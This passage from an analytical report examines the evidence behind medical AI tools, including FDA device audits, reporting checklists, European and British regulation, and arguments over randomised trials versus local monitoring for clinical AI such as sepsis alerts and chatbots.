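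Reporting guidelines also vary in quality. Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, scored 27 of them with AGREE II, a standard tool for appraising guidelines. For rigour of development, CONSORT-AI scored 97%, STARD-AI 99%, CLAIM 29%, and another general checklist, MINIMAR, 18%. These scores are only a rough guide, because AGREE II was designed to appraise advice on treating patients. For example, Vinay and colleagues fault TRIPOD+AI for not presenting options for managing a health condition, which is not its purpose. They also list PROBAST+AI, a tool for assessing risk of bias, as a reporting guideline, and busy authors will probably make similar mistakes.

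Length is another problem, and Vinay and colleagues warn that STARD-AI's extra items could put researchers off. The number of guidelines seems a smaller worry, since the seven in the table near the start of this section cover most studies. The practical difficulty is getting the right guideline to each author. Martindale and colleagues suggest that authors could enter their study type in a journal's submission system, which would then supply the matching checklist automatically. This would save work for authors and editors.

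### Compliance on paper, and weak studies reported well

Researchers can comply with much of TRIPOD+AI by stating what they did not do, such as write a protocol, register the study or involve patients. Google could meet the code-sharing item today by saying that its code is unavailable, although it would have to disclose the training settings that its critics asked for. Allowing such statements is a weakness of the guideline, but they are still better than silence, because a reviewer can then ask why the study had no protocol.

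A more serious objection is that a well-reported study can still be a bad one. A developer could test a model on its own archived records, count sepsis from billing codes, describe all this in full, and score close to 100% on a reporting checklist. Readers may then take the score as a measure of the study's quality, as already happens with CLAIM. *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology* acknowledges that CLAIM was not built to assess bias, but defends using it to judge methods on the grounds that papers in higher-ranked journals tend to comply better. That pattern shows at most that editors at those journals are stricter about reporting.

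In NEJM AI's *Beyond the Hype* (2026), Xiao Liu, who led the work on CONSORT-AI and now has posts at Microsoft AI and the University of Birmingham, describes reporting guidelines as tools for transparency, not prescriptions. Collins and colleagues take the same position, and their checklist covers how researchers report a study but leaves the choice of methods to them. On this view, setting a minimum standard for the evidence itself is a separate job for journals and regulators.

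The Epic paper supports that defence. The best reason to discount its 60% sensitivity is that the study excluded some early sepsis cases, and readers know this only because Wong and colleagues reported it.

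## What evidence stands behind authorised AI devices

Reporting guidelines can only improve published studies, and for many AI devices on the American market, the main public account of the evidence is a short summary that the FDA releases with its decision. The agency also keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, and several teams have reviewed it to see how much testing the devices had.

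The FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries, about three quarters of them in radiology, after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The FDA authorised 18 such devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA does not claim that the list is complete, and it finds devices mainly by looking for AI terms in their authorisation documents. The list does not include software that never went through review, such as Epic's sepsis model.

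### Three devices out of 1,357

The largest of these audits, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, *PLOS Digital Health*, August 2026), covered every device on the list up to 5 December 2025.

| | Devices | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted results in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
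| Linked to a peer-reviewed paper | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

The paper counted a trial's main outcome as patient-centred if it was something like death, serious illness, readmission to hospital or quality of life. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for these, and in three it was something like workflow. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. Nine trials had fewer than 100 participants, and only nine reported results for any subgroup of patients. The abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective, but the paper's breakdown lists four as retrospective.

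Trials were especially rare in radiology, where three of the 1,059 devices had one, compared with 31 of the 298 devices in all other specialties.

### What the audit missed

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked up the trial registration numbers that appeared in the FDA's 510(k) summaries, rather than searching the trial registry for each device. A trial therefore counted only if the company had cited it when it applied for clearance. This method misses trials that began after clearance and trials that academics ran on their own.

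Abulibdeh and colleagues missed MASAI, the largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening, although they cite its first paper in their introduction. MASAI tested the software Transpara, which the FDA first cleared in 2018. But the trial took place only in Sweden, and they list no single-country trials from outside the United States. Including MASAI might not have added Transpara to the three devices at the bottom of the table, because the trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which they could have classed as a measure of accuracy.

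The number of devices supported by a published paper is the least reliable figure. Three audits have tried to count them, and the results depend almost entirely on where the researchers looked.

| Audit | Devices | What counted as having a paper | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* | 692 | The FDA document linked to one | 1.9% |
| Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* | 691 | A search by device, manufacturer or institution found one | 39.4% |
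| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | A paper cited a trial number from the FDA summary | 0.9% |

Roughly two in five devices on the 2023 list had some published research, though much of it used old data. The figure of twelve devices with peer-reviewed publications covers only those with a publication from a registered trial that the FDA summary mentions.

There is still a shortage of outcome evidence. Lin and colleagues read the FDA's summaries for the 691 devices and found that six reported a randomised trial and three reported patient outcomes, which is close to the later result. The two results are only partly independent, since both teams relied on the FDA's documents. *The role of patient reported outcome measures in trials* searched trial registrations directly and found 627 trials of AI health technologies by September 2022, but its search was not limited to devices on the FDA's list.

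Han and colleagues found 86 randomised trials. Even if each had tested a different device on the 2023 list, seven devices in eight would still have had no randomised trial. The number of devices with outcome evidence is probably well above three, but it is a small share of the list.

### How the 510(k) route produces this pattern

Of the 691 devices that Lin and colleagues examined, 668 (96.7%) had 510(k) clearance, which is based on comparison with an older device. Another 20 came through the De Novo route and three through premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices. If nobody tested the older device on patient outcomes, the company has no outcome result to match.

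Viz.ai and Aidoc did not have to show that patients recovered better to get FDA authorisation for software that flags urgent brain scans. In February 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for Viz.ai's ContaCT, which looks for a blocked artery on a CT scan and alerts a stroke specialist. The supporting evidence included a study of 300 stored scans. In August the agency cleared Aidoc's BriefCase, with ContaCT as the predicate. BriefCase looks for bleeding, but the FDA accepted that both products do the same job of bringing urgent scans to a specialist's attention sooner. Aidoc tested its software on stored scans against a target of 80% for sensitivity and specificity.

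Some companies submit no clinical data. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 22.8% of orthopaedic AI devices had no clinical testing and relied on their similarity to a predicate, while 8.6% had a formal trial. The share without testing was highest, at four out of seven, among devices that used the "special" 510(k), a shorter review for companies that modify their own cleared products. A small change to a tested product may not need a new study, but the evidence for the original product may also have been limited. About a third of the AI devices with 510(k) clearance descend from devices that contained no AI, according to research that Lin and colleagues cite.

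Commercial incentives also discourage outcome trials. A company that pays for one doesn't get clearance any faster, and its competitors can use the product as a predicate without running their own trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that investors value a start-up largely on whether it has clearance, and that insurers often pay for cleared devices regardless of the outcome evidence.

Earlier audits found much the same. In 2021 Eric Wu and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that 126 of 130 AI devices had been tested only retrospectively. Lin and colleagues, whose list of devices ran to July 2023, found that nearly half the summaries still did not state the study design. Where the summaries gave the timing of data collection, 83% of studies were retrospective. The median sample was 300 people, and only 31 summaries described the participants' demographics.

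Companies made test data public for 28% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards, compared with 2% of earlier ones. The share with a bias assessment rose from 3% to 19%, but the share with a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%. Newer devices were also less likely to have a peer-reviewed paper, though their developers had less time to publish.

### Which devices need an outcome trial

Abulibdeh and colleagues want the FDA to require evidence in stages. Before clearance, a company would test its device on varied past data and report the patients' demographics. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 people in ordinary clinical work. Afterwards, it would run a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 people, measuring patient-centred outcomes.

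The last stage would need about 2.7 million participants if it were applied to every device on the list, and for many devices it would be pointless. The list includes whole PET/CT scanners whose software reduces blur from a patient's breathing, and programs that measure the volume of parts of the brain. Researchers can check these volume measurements against expert measurements and repeat scans. A randomised trial of such a program's effect on deaths would mostly test what doctors did with the measurements.

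For devices that do need an outcome trial, 2,000 people may be far too few. Suppose a sepsis alert cuts deaths from 10% to 8.5%, the same relative reduction as in the Saudi screening trial. A trial randomising individual patients would need nearly 12,000 for an 80% chance of detecting this. With 2,000, it could reliably detect only a fall to about 6.5%, a larger effect than anyone should expect from an alert. The MASAI trial needed more than 100,000 women to measure interval cancers.

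A fixed number for all devices is therefore a poor rule. It makes more sense to ask for outcome trials where software decides who gets care or replaces a clinician's judgement, and to accept good accuracy studies where it measures something a clinician can check. Shroff (2026) notes in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* that a device without outcome data has unproven benefit but is not necessarily ineffective.

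The most persuasive and least expensive part of the proposal by Abulibdeh and colleagues is that companies should publicly register prospective studies, including the protocol and analysis plan. This would make it harder to hide bad results, and future auditors would not have to reconstruct the evidence from trial numbers in FDA summaries.

Their argument about harm is weaker. They illustrate the danger with the first Epic sepsis model and Watson for Oncology, which they describe as FDA-cleared. Epic's model was used without clearance, and there is no sign that Watson for Oncology ever had it. Both cases show what can happen when software avoids review, which is a different problem from a review that requires too little evidence.

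### Recalls and what they reveal

In the United States, a recall can mean correcting a device, for instance with a software update, as well as removing it from use. Lin and colleagues found that companies had recalled 40 of the 691 devices (5.8%) a total of 113 times, and that 85 of those recalls were for software problems. The FDA had also received 489 reports of adverse events involving 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Lee and colleagues, cited by Abulibdeh and colleagues, found that 6% of 950 devices had been recalled, and that nearly half of the recalls came in the first year after clearance.

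Lin and colleagues note that other 510(k) devices, such as surgical tools and implants, have higher rates of recalls and adverse events, so these figures do not show that AI devices are unusually dangerous. Four devices accounted for nearly half of the 113 recalls. Many of the faults had little to do with AI, such as a scanner loud enough to damage hearing, a jammed locking mechanism and images that appeared the wrong way round. In one case, though, software had such low sensitivity that it delayed diagnosis.

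The figures also don't show that the devices are accurate. People notice a jammed scanner at once and report it, but if the software and the radiologist both miss a small tumour, nobody knows there is anything to report. When the cancer appears a year later, few people would connect it with the software. Lin and colleagues expect the FDA's adverse event database to miss such errors, and suggest linking monitoring to patients' electronic records.

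### The petition to skip review

Weak reporting after launch became the main issue in a dispute over radiology software. In October 2025 the FDA received a petition on behalf of the Australian company Harrison.ai to exempt several types of image-reading software from 510(k) review. The exemption would have let a company with clearance for one such product launch others without review if it followed a plan for monitoring them.

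Harrison.ai argues in *Closing the AI innovation gap* that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there. The company blames regulation for this gap, but the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025 alone. Wendie Berg complains that nobody reimburses clinics for using AI, which seems a likelier explanation for at least part of the gap.

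The FDA received more than 45 comments on the petition and refused it on 1 April 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Most of the comments opposed the petition. Carey sets out the agency's reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Over several years, the FDA had put every 510(k) application for one type of detection software on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results. Many of those applicants already had clearance for a similar product, so experience with one device had not ensured good testing of the next.

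The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists would easily notice if the software got worse. A doctor reading a screening mammogram often cannot tell whether the software's warning is right without a biopsy.

This is the best public evidence that 510(k) review is useful, because it shows reviewers catching flaws in the accuracy studies that companies submit. Clearance is evidently more than the formality critics sometimes imply, but it does not address whether a device benefits patients.

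### Rules for the period after authorisation

Developers want to update AI software often, but a significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new submission. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market*, a study of 69 image-reading devices authorised by mid-2022, found eight that companies had improved and resubmitted.

In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the company lists the changes it intends to make, describes how it will test each one and what results would be acceptable, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new submission. For example, a mammography company could plan to retrain its software on images from a new scanner and release the update only if sensitivity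 and specificity on a fixed set of test images did not fall.

The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and recommended them to Harrison.ai as a way to get some of what the company wanted. A June 2026 entry in *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA's log of device announcements, lists a new class of imaging software whose name includes such a plan. The plans generally do not require prospective or outcome evidence, so a company need not check how doctors respond to an update.

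The FDA has not finished its broader guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life cycle. The January 2025 draft recommends that companies describe their training and test data, report accuracy for relevant groups of patients, and explain how they will monitor performance after launch where monitoring is needed to control risk. It would not require outcome trials, and even the final version would not be legally binding. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October 2026 the agency made finishing the guidance a priority for the following 12 months. The FDA's special controls for sepsis software already legally require its makers to monitor accuracy, but most other AI devices have no equivalent requirement.

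In September 2025 the FDA also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect a decline when patients or equipment change. Comments closed that December. The request created no new duties. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, with questions about testing before launch and monitoring afterwards. It also plans to draft guidance on these devices.

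### Europe and Britain

European law is stricter than the 510(k) route in some respects, but it does not routinely require outcome trials either.

| Rules | Prospective study before sale? | Evidence that patients do better? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA 510(k) clearance | Not generally | No |
| FDA De Novo classification | Depends on the device | Rarely; DermaSensor had to show that doctors' accuracy improved |
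| EU device regulation | Normally for the highest-risk class, with exceptions | Must show clinical benefit, which can be a better diagnosis |
| EU AI Act | No | No |
| Great Britain's device rules | Not for most software | Not as a rule |

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or above, and in class III, the highest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Devices in these classes need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national government. Under the older directive, makers of many health apps could certify their own products, a system that a 2020 *BMJ* review of skin cancer apps criticised. Some older products can stay on sale under transitional rules until the end of 2028.

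Every device in the EU needs a clinical evaluation, but for most software a company can base it on retrospective accuracy studies. The regulation requires clinical benefit but defines it to include outcomes "related to diagnosis", so accurate software can qualify without evidence about what happens to patients later. After launch, the EU requires companies to keep collecting clinical data on their devices or justify not doing so, whereas the FDA requires this of only some. The EU publishes no list of AI devices comparable to the FDA's, so outsiders would struggle to repeat the American audits there.

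The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. It treats an AI medical device as high-risk if it needs a notified body's approval, as most diagnostic software does under Rule 11. The developer must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and test the system against measures chosen in advance. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed changing the Act so that they would no longer apply directly to medical devices. The proposals gave developers good reason to wait before spending much on compliance.

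Great Britain still regulates devices under 2002 rules based on the old EU directives, so much software remains in the lowest risk class. The device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), plans to move more of it into higher classes. Its first changes, in force since June 2025, set more detailed requirements for monitoring devices after launch and give manufacturers 15 days instead of 30 to report serious incidents. In the MHRA's AI Airlock programme, companies and regulators work out how to test difficult products. In September 2025, the agency also set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

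None of these British reforms makes outcome trials a general condition of sale. The pressure for prospective evidence comes from the bodies that decide what the NHS uses. The screening committee declined to recommend AI for reading mammograms until it had better evidence, and NICE made its approval of DERM depend on further studies. Private clinics can buy the same software without waiting for either body.

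## Nature Medicine's 2026 call for an evidence standard and the dispute around it

Regulators in the United States and Europe do not ask most developers to show that their tools improve patient outcomes, so journals, health services and hospitals have had to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough. In April 2026 *Nature Medicine* addressed the question in an editorial, "Show us the evidence for the value of medical AI". The journal had earlier published the TREWS study, the source of Bayesian Health's 18% mortality claim.

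### What the editors asked for

The editors note that evidence of value for patients, clinicians or health systems "remains scarce", while claims of clinical impact are becoming more common in papers and product materials. Tangermann, in *Top Medical Journal Publishes Searing Article Warning Against Medical AI*, quotes them as saying that "there is no clear agreement on what level of evidence should be required" before anyone treats such a claim as credible. As a result, they argue, hospitals often adopt tools too early.

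Sensitivity and AUROC measure the software's performance, not its effect on care. The editors, quoted in PulseAugur's *Medical AI's real-world value questioned amid workflow challenges*, explain that an accurate system may still fail if its results arrive at the wrong time or are hard to understand, or if staff respond to them inconsistently or find that they disrupt their work. The results from version 1 of Epic's sepsis model were poorly timed. Older mammography software may have failed because radiologists learned to ignore its marks.

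The editors want an agreed framework that sets out how to evaluate these products and which measures and benchmarks to use. Brady lists the principles behind it in *Nature editorial calls for scientific evidence validating medical AI*. Evidence should match the strength of the claim, and developers should keep gathering it after launch. Evaluations should cover clinical impact as well as statistical accuracy. A company that claims its tool saves work should have to study the tool in use and show that it does not add delay or burden.

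Accounts of the editorial differ over how closely it compares software with drugs. According to Brady's summary, AI should meet the same standard as drug development. *Medical AI is spreading faster than the evidence behind it*, in Developments Today, treats drugs as an example of staged proof and allows for software changing faster and varying more. The second reading fits better with matching evidence to the claim, because a drug company can't avoid trials by claiming less.

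An external validation on past patients would support a claim that high scores from a sepsis alert are associated with sepsis. A claim that the alert saves nurses time requires counting alerts and interruptions on a real ward, and a claim that it saves lives requires comparing deaths with and without it. But a software company can sell the alert on the first claim alone and let buyers assume that it saves lives.

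So the standard also needs a minimum that depends on what happens to a patient when the tool is wrong. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* (Rudzicz, 2026) offers a rough scale, with drafting notes and summarising records at the low end, support for reading images in the middle, and autonomous diagnosis, treatment recommendations and advice given directly to patients at the top.

### Similar warnings

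The *JAMA* Summit report of October 2025 came from a meeting the journal held a year earlier. Medical Economics summarises it as a warning that health systems are deploying tools with little evidence that they improve outcomes or even do no harm. The report has a wider scope than the editorial, including consumer health apps, billing software and hybrid products that handle documentation but may also suggest a diagnosis. The hybrids deserve more attention than they get, because a hospital may buy one to reduce paperwork and never test its effect on treatment.

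Jenna Wiens, whose group had shown how much Epic's first model depended on doctors' suspicions, published a short commentary in *Nature Medicine* on 21 April 2026 with Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto. They asked whether AI is improving health care, and Isenegger (2026), in *Is AI in Hospitals Really Helping Patients?*, summarises their answer as that in many cases nobody knows. They partly blamed research funding, which may favour novelty and performance figures over careful evaluation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*. About 65% of American hospitals already use predictive AI, according to ICT&health's *AI in healthcare* (2026).

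GMJ News' *NHS £10bn AI Investment Lacks Robust Evidence Framework, BMJ Analysis Finds* (2026) reports on a *BMJ* analysis of a £10 billion investment in England's NHS that is supposed to bring £41 billion in benefits. According to the analysis, digital systems face far weaker evidence standards than medicines, which leaves a gap in accountability. It calls for trials and independent assessment before widespread deployment. The headline treats the whole sum as AI spending, but the government's 2025 spending review set aside up to £10 billion for NHS technology of all kinds. If this is the same money, only part of it is for AI.

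These statements largely repeat one observation, that accuracy studies far outnumber outcome studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They also don't establish what a hospital should do about that imbalance.

### 4,609 papers and 19 trials

In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025, more than three a day.

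| What the study used | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40.3% |
| Exam-style questions | 1,704 | 37.0% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 22.7% |
| Real patient data, in a prospective randomised trial | 19 | 0.4% |

At least a quarter of the studies had a sample smaller than 30. In 1,046 direct comparisons, the models did better than people in 33%, and the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had. Chen and colleagues used language models to help sort the papers, so some classifications may be wrong, but not enough to change the overall findings.

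The 0.4% is a little unfair to the field. Exam-style studies take few resources, so they will outnumber trials in any field, and nobody needs a trial for every paper. The number of trials matters more, and it is growing. *Large language models in medicine*, a review of trials up to 2024, found five published and 22 under way. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* lists eight in primary care alone. Ko and colleagues, whose review of reporting quality ran to April 2026, assessed 74 trial reports. The reviews count trials differently, and the 74 may include trials on written cases, which Chen and colleagues would have left out of their 19.

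The exam-style studies are a poor substitute for trials. Stanford Medicine (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed multiple-choice questions so that the right answer became "none of the other answers". The questions required the same clinical reasoning, but the accuracy of leading systems fell, in some cases by more than a third. Reiter (2026) sensibly concludes in *AI in Healthcare* that benchmarks can filter out really bad tools but cannot identify good ones.

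### The case for randomised trials first

In *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, the cardiologist Eric Topol argues that language models need large prospective studies, ideally randomised, before doctors rely on them for critical diagnoses or treatment decisions. He also argues that independent reviewers should judge the health outcomes. His main reason is that people use these tools differently from how benchmarks test them, and only a trial with real users can show the difference.

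In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 members of the British public written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use a language model or whatever source they would normally choose. Rudzicz compares how the models did alone with how people did when using them.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
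| Chose the right next step, such as calling an ambulance | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group, even though the models would have passed an accuracy test on naming conditions. This may be partly because of what users tell the software. Topol mentions a separate study in which people described their symptoms less well to an AI than to a doctor.

Trials can also find benefits. In one randomised trial, ophthalmologists who used AI made the correct diagnosis in 92.2% of cases, against 75.4% for those without it. A specialist can probably question and correct a model's answer better than a patient can. But the result concerns diagnoses at a single hospital, not patients' sight, so it does not show that such models are ready for general use.

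MASAI enrolled more than 100,000 women, so large trials of clinical AI are feasible. A harder objection to answer is that good trials may not change practice. Topol points to 44 randomised trials of AI for colonoscopy, which consistently show that doctors using it find more adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI is still not a standard part of the procedure. Topol treats this as a missed opportunity, but the trials used adenoma detection as a substitute for cancer outcomes, and most adenomas never become cancer. A guideline panel writing in the *BMJ* in 2025 advised against routine use because it expected little effect on cancer and more follow-up examinations.

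### The case for local checks and monitoring

A trial shows how a tool worked in the hospitals that took part. Epic's first sepsis model did little better than chance at some hospitals and clearly better at others in the same network, so a good average result would not have meant that it worked at all of them. Supporters of staged local validation therefore want every hospital to test a tool on its own patients, even if it has already been tested in trials.

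Rudzicz sets out the steps. The hospital defines a narrow task and what the tool will be compared with. It runs the software silently, checks its accuracy on the people the tool will score, and then introduces it gradually while tracking how often staff override it. The hospital also decides in advance what result would make it switch the tool off. Hospitals are most likely to skip this last step, because a team that has spent a year installing software will find reasons to keep it.

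American hospitals have official advice along these lines. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry-backed group, published voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly. It has seven elements:

- a governance structure and written policies
- patient privacy and openness with patients about AI
- data security
- continuing quality monitoring
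- confidential reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- staff training

None of the seven is a trial of patient outcomes. But the approach costs much less than a trial, a hospital can repeat it after every update, and it catches technical failures like the one that broke the Toronto kidney model.

In a national survey that Paige Nong and colleagues published in *Health Affairs* in 2025, only 61% of the hospitals using predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data, and only 44% had checked them for bias. According to a commentary from the National Academy of Medicine, few institutions can name the level of performance that would trigger a reassessment, and almost none have clear lines of accountability. Voluntary guidance may help hospitals that already have data scientists, but it does much less for small hospitals that would have to hire them.

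Local validation can also miss problems even when a hospital has enough staff to do it. A hospital that tested Bean's models without people using them would have recorded 94.9% and gone ahead. Rudzicz gives the example of a widely used American algorithm that picked patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. It predicted costs well, so a hospital that monitored the accuracy of those predictions would have found nothing wrong. But less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm ranked Black patients too low. Correcting the target would have raised their share of the patients flagged for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

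Rudzicz ranks types of evidence from benchmarks at the bottom to "live clinical trial or monitored deployment" at the top. Ranking trials and monitored deployment equally leaves out the main disagreement. Monitoring usually lacks the control group that a trial has, so a hospital can see that something got worse without knowing whether the tool was responsible.

### The case for using it now

The first argument for early use is that doctors and patients already use generative AI. Topol cites an American Medical Association survey of 1,700 doctors from March 2026, in which 72% used it for at least one purpose and 35% used it in direct patient care. Surveys also suggest that about 12% of American adults use a chatbot every day. If a hospital bans these tools until trial results are available, its doctors may use them anyway on their own phones, with nobody keeping track.

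Waiting also leads to deaths if a tool works. If a sepsis alert cut deaths from 10% to 8.5% of patients, a hospital with 1,000 sepsis patients a year would have 15 more deaths for each year it delayed. Rudzicz makes the same point about diabetic eye screening, which software could have brought to places without specialists.

The software may also change before a trial's results come out, because a developer can update a sepsis algorithm weekly and a generative model daily, according to Stanford Medicine's (2025) description of the *JAMA* report.

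Tracking is the weak part of this position. Hospitals struggle to spot a tool that makes no difference, though staff quickly notice and report one that crashes or invents a drug allergy. Computer-aided detection for mammograms had been on the market for nine years before a large study found that it was not helping. Epic's claim of 44% lower odds of death rests on a before-and-after comparison, which is the kind of evidence that tracking produces.

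Early release has already gone wrong with chatbots. According to Topol, researchers who tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product for the public, on simulated patients found that it misjudged emergencies, including diabetic ketoacidosis and impending respiratory failure. OpenAI could have run that test in a few days before launch. It requires only a list of emergencies that any emergency doctor could write, so there are options between a five-year trial and no trial.

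Small supervised studies are a better model for early use. Topol describes one in which a diagnostic chatbot took part in the care of 100 adults, and its diagnoses and treatment plans were about as good as those of primary care doctors. The study can't show that the chatbot improves care, because it had few patients and no randomised control group, but it is a reasonable way to look for obvious danger before a trial.

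### Does it matter that the tested model is out of date?

Topol concedes that by the time a peer-reviewed paper appears, the model in it is usually obsolete. For example, a study in *Science* in the spring of 2026 tested OpenAI's o1, a text-only model, when the company's current model was GPT-5.5, which also handles images and has since been replaced. In a simulation based on emergency room cases, o1 made better initial triage decisions than two doctors. Raj Manrai, one of the study's senior researchers, concluded that "the science has reached a point where trials are justified". In a commentary reported in ENN's *Medical AI Moving Faster than Safety Checks*, Flinders University researchers also warned against equating strong results in controlled studies with readiness for routine care.

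Enthusiasts can dismiss any disappointing result by saying that the newer model would have done better, and sometimes they will be right. The strength of this objection depends on why the old model failed.

In Bean's trial, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, and people using them scored some 60 points lower. Even a perfect model could add only about five points to the models' own score, so better medical knowledge would do little to close that gap. A newer model might still help by asking better questions and giving a clearer answer, but someone would have to test that on people. The models alone chose the right next step only 56.3% of the time, so a stronger model could make a large difference there, and the trial's result is a poor guide to how it would perform.

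The objection that a trial of an old model doesn't apply to its successor also holds when the trial's results are good. A company that wants to use the eye care result to advertise its next version needs some evidence that the new version behaves the same way.

Topol tells those who doubt old results that developers should prove the newer model is better and publish quickly as a preprint. This is right, but a preprint doesn't shorten the trial itself, so results from a slow trial will still be late.

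### Trials that can keep up

The simplest remedy is to let the software change during the trial. Researchers can randomise wards or clinics to have access to a tool, and specify in the protocol which updates the developer may make and what tests each must pass first. The trial then measures the effect of a service that the developer keeps up to date, which is what hospitals buy. It can't show precisely which version caused any benefit or harm, so the researchers need to record when each version was in use.

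Another option is a platform trial, which keeps one control group throughout and adds or drops treatments. The British RECOVERY trial used this design for Covid and found within about three months that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths in patients who needed oxygen. A group of hospitals could compare several sepsis alerts or chatbots this way and replace a version when a better one appeared.

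Trials of AI can be fast when the outcome appears quickly. In a two-month trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 doctors to usual care or to one of two AI scribes, which write visit notes from recorded conversations. Doctors using Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group, while those using Microsoft's product saved too little time to distinguish from chance. This is the kind of implementation study that the *Nature Medicine* editors want behind claims of workflow benefit, but it doesn't show whether the notes were good for patients.

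A trial that measures deaths needs more patients but not necessarily much more time. Detecting a fall in sepsis deaths from 10% to 8.5% takes nearly 12,000 patients. Mass General Brigham recorded 5,832 sepsis cases in almost six months, so one hospital group of that size could randomly hide alerts for half its patients and have enough cases in about a year. Ten such groups would need five or six weeks, plus time for setup and follow-up. Epic's first version was on the market for at least five years before the second appeared, so the pace of software updates did not prevent a trial of that product.

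The calculation is somewhat optimistic, because nurses who see alerts for some patients may become more watchful with the others, which would hide part of the benefit. Randomising whole wards avoids this but requires more patients, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar results. Either design also depends on hospitals willing to switch an alert off for some patients, which a hospital that already believes in its alert may consider unethical.

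Randomising is easier before the rollout. A hospital group rarely installs software everywhere on the same day, so it can draw lots to decide which wards get it first, as the Saudi sepsis trial did. Every ward still gets the tool, and no one waits longer than they would have anyway. For most hospital tools, this meets each side's strongest demand, because it provides a control group without much delay. The extra work is mostly in planning. Interest in faster testing is growing in Britain. *Making rapid evaluation of AI in health care a reality* (Ereira, 2026) describes work by the Health Foundation, a charity, and others on the rapid evaluation of AI tools.

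Public chatbots are harder to test in randomised trials, since no hospital controls who uses them. Researchers can still randomise who is offered a chatbot, as the Dutch insurance trial did with free access to a skin cancer app. But many people in the control group will use a chatbot anyway, which shrinks the measured effect, so such a trial would have to be very large.
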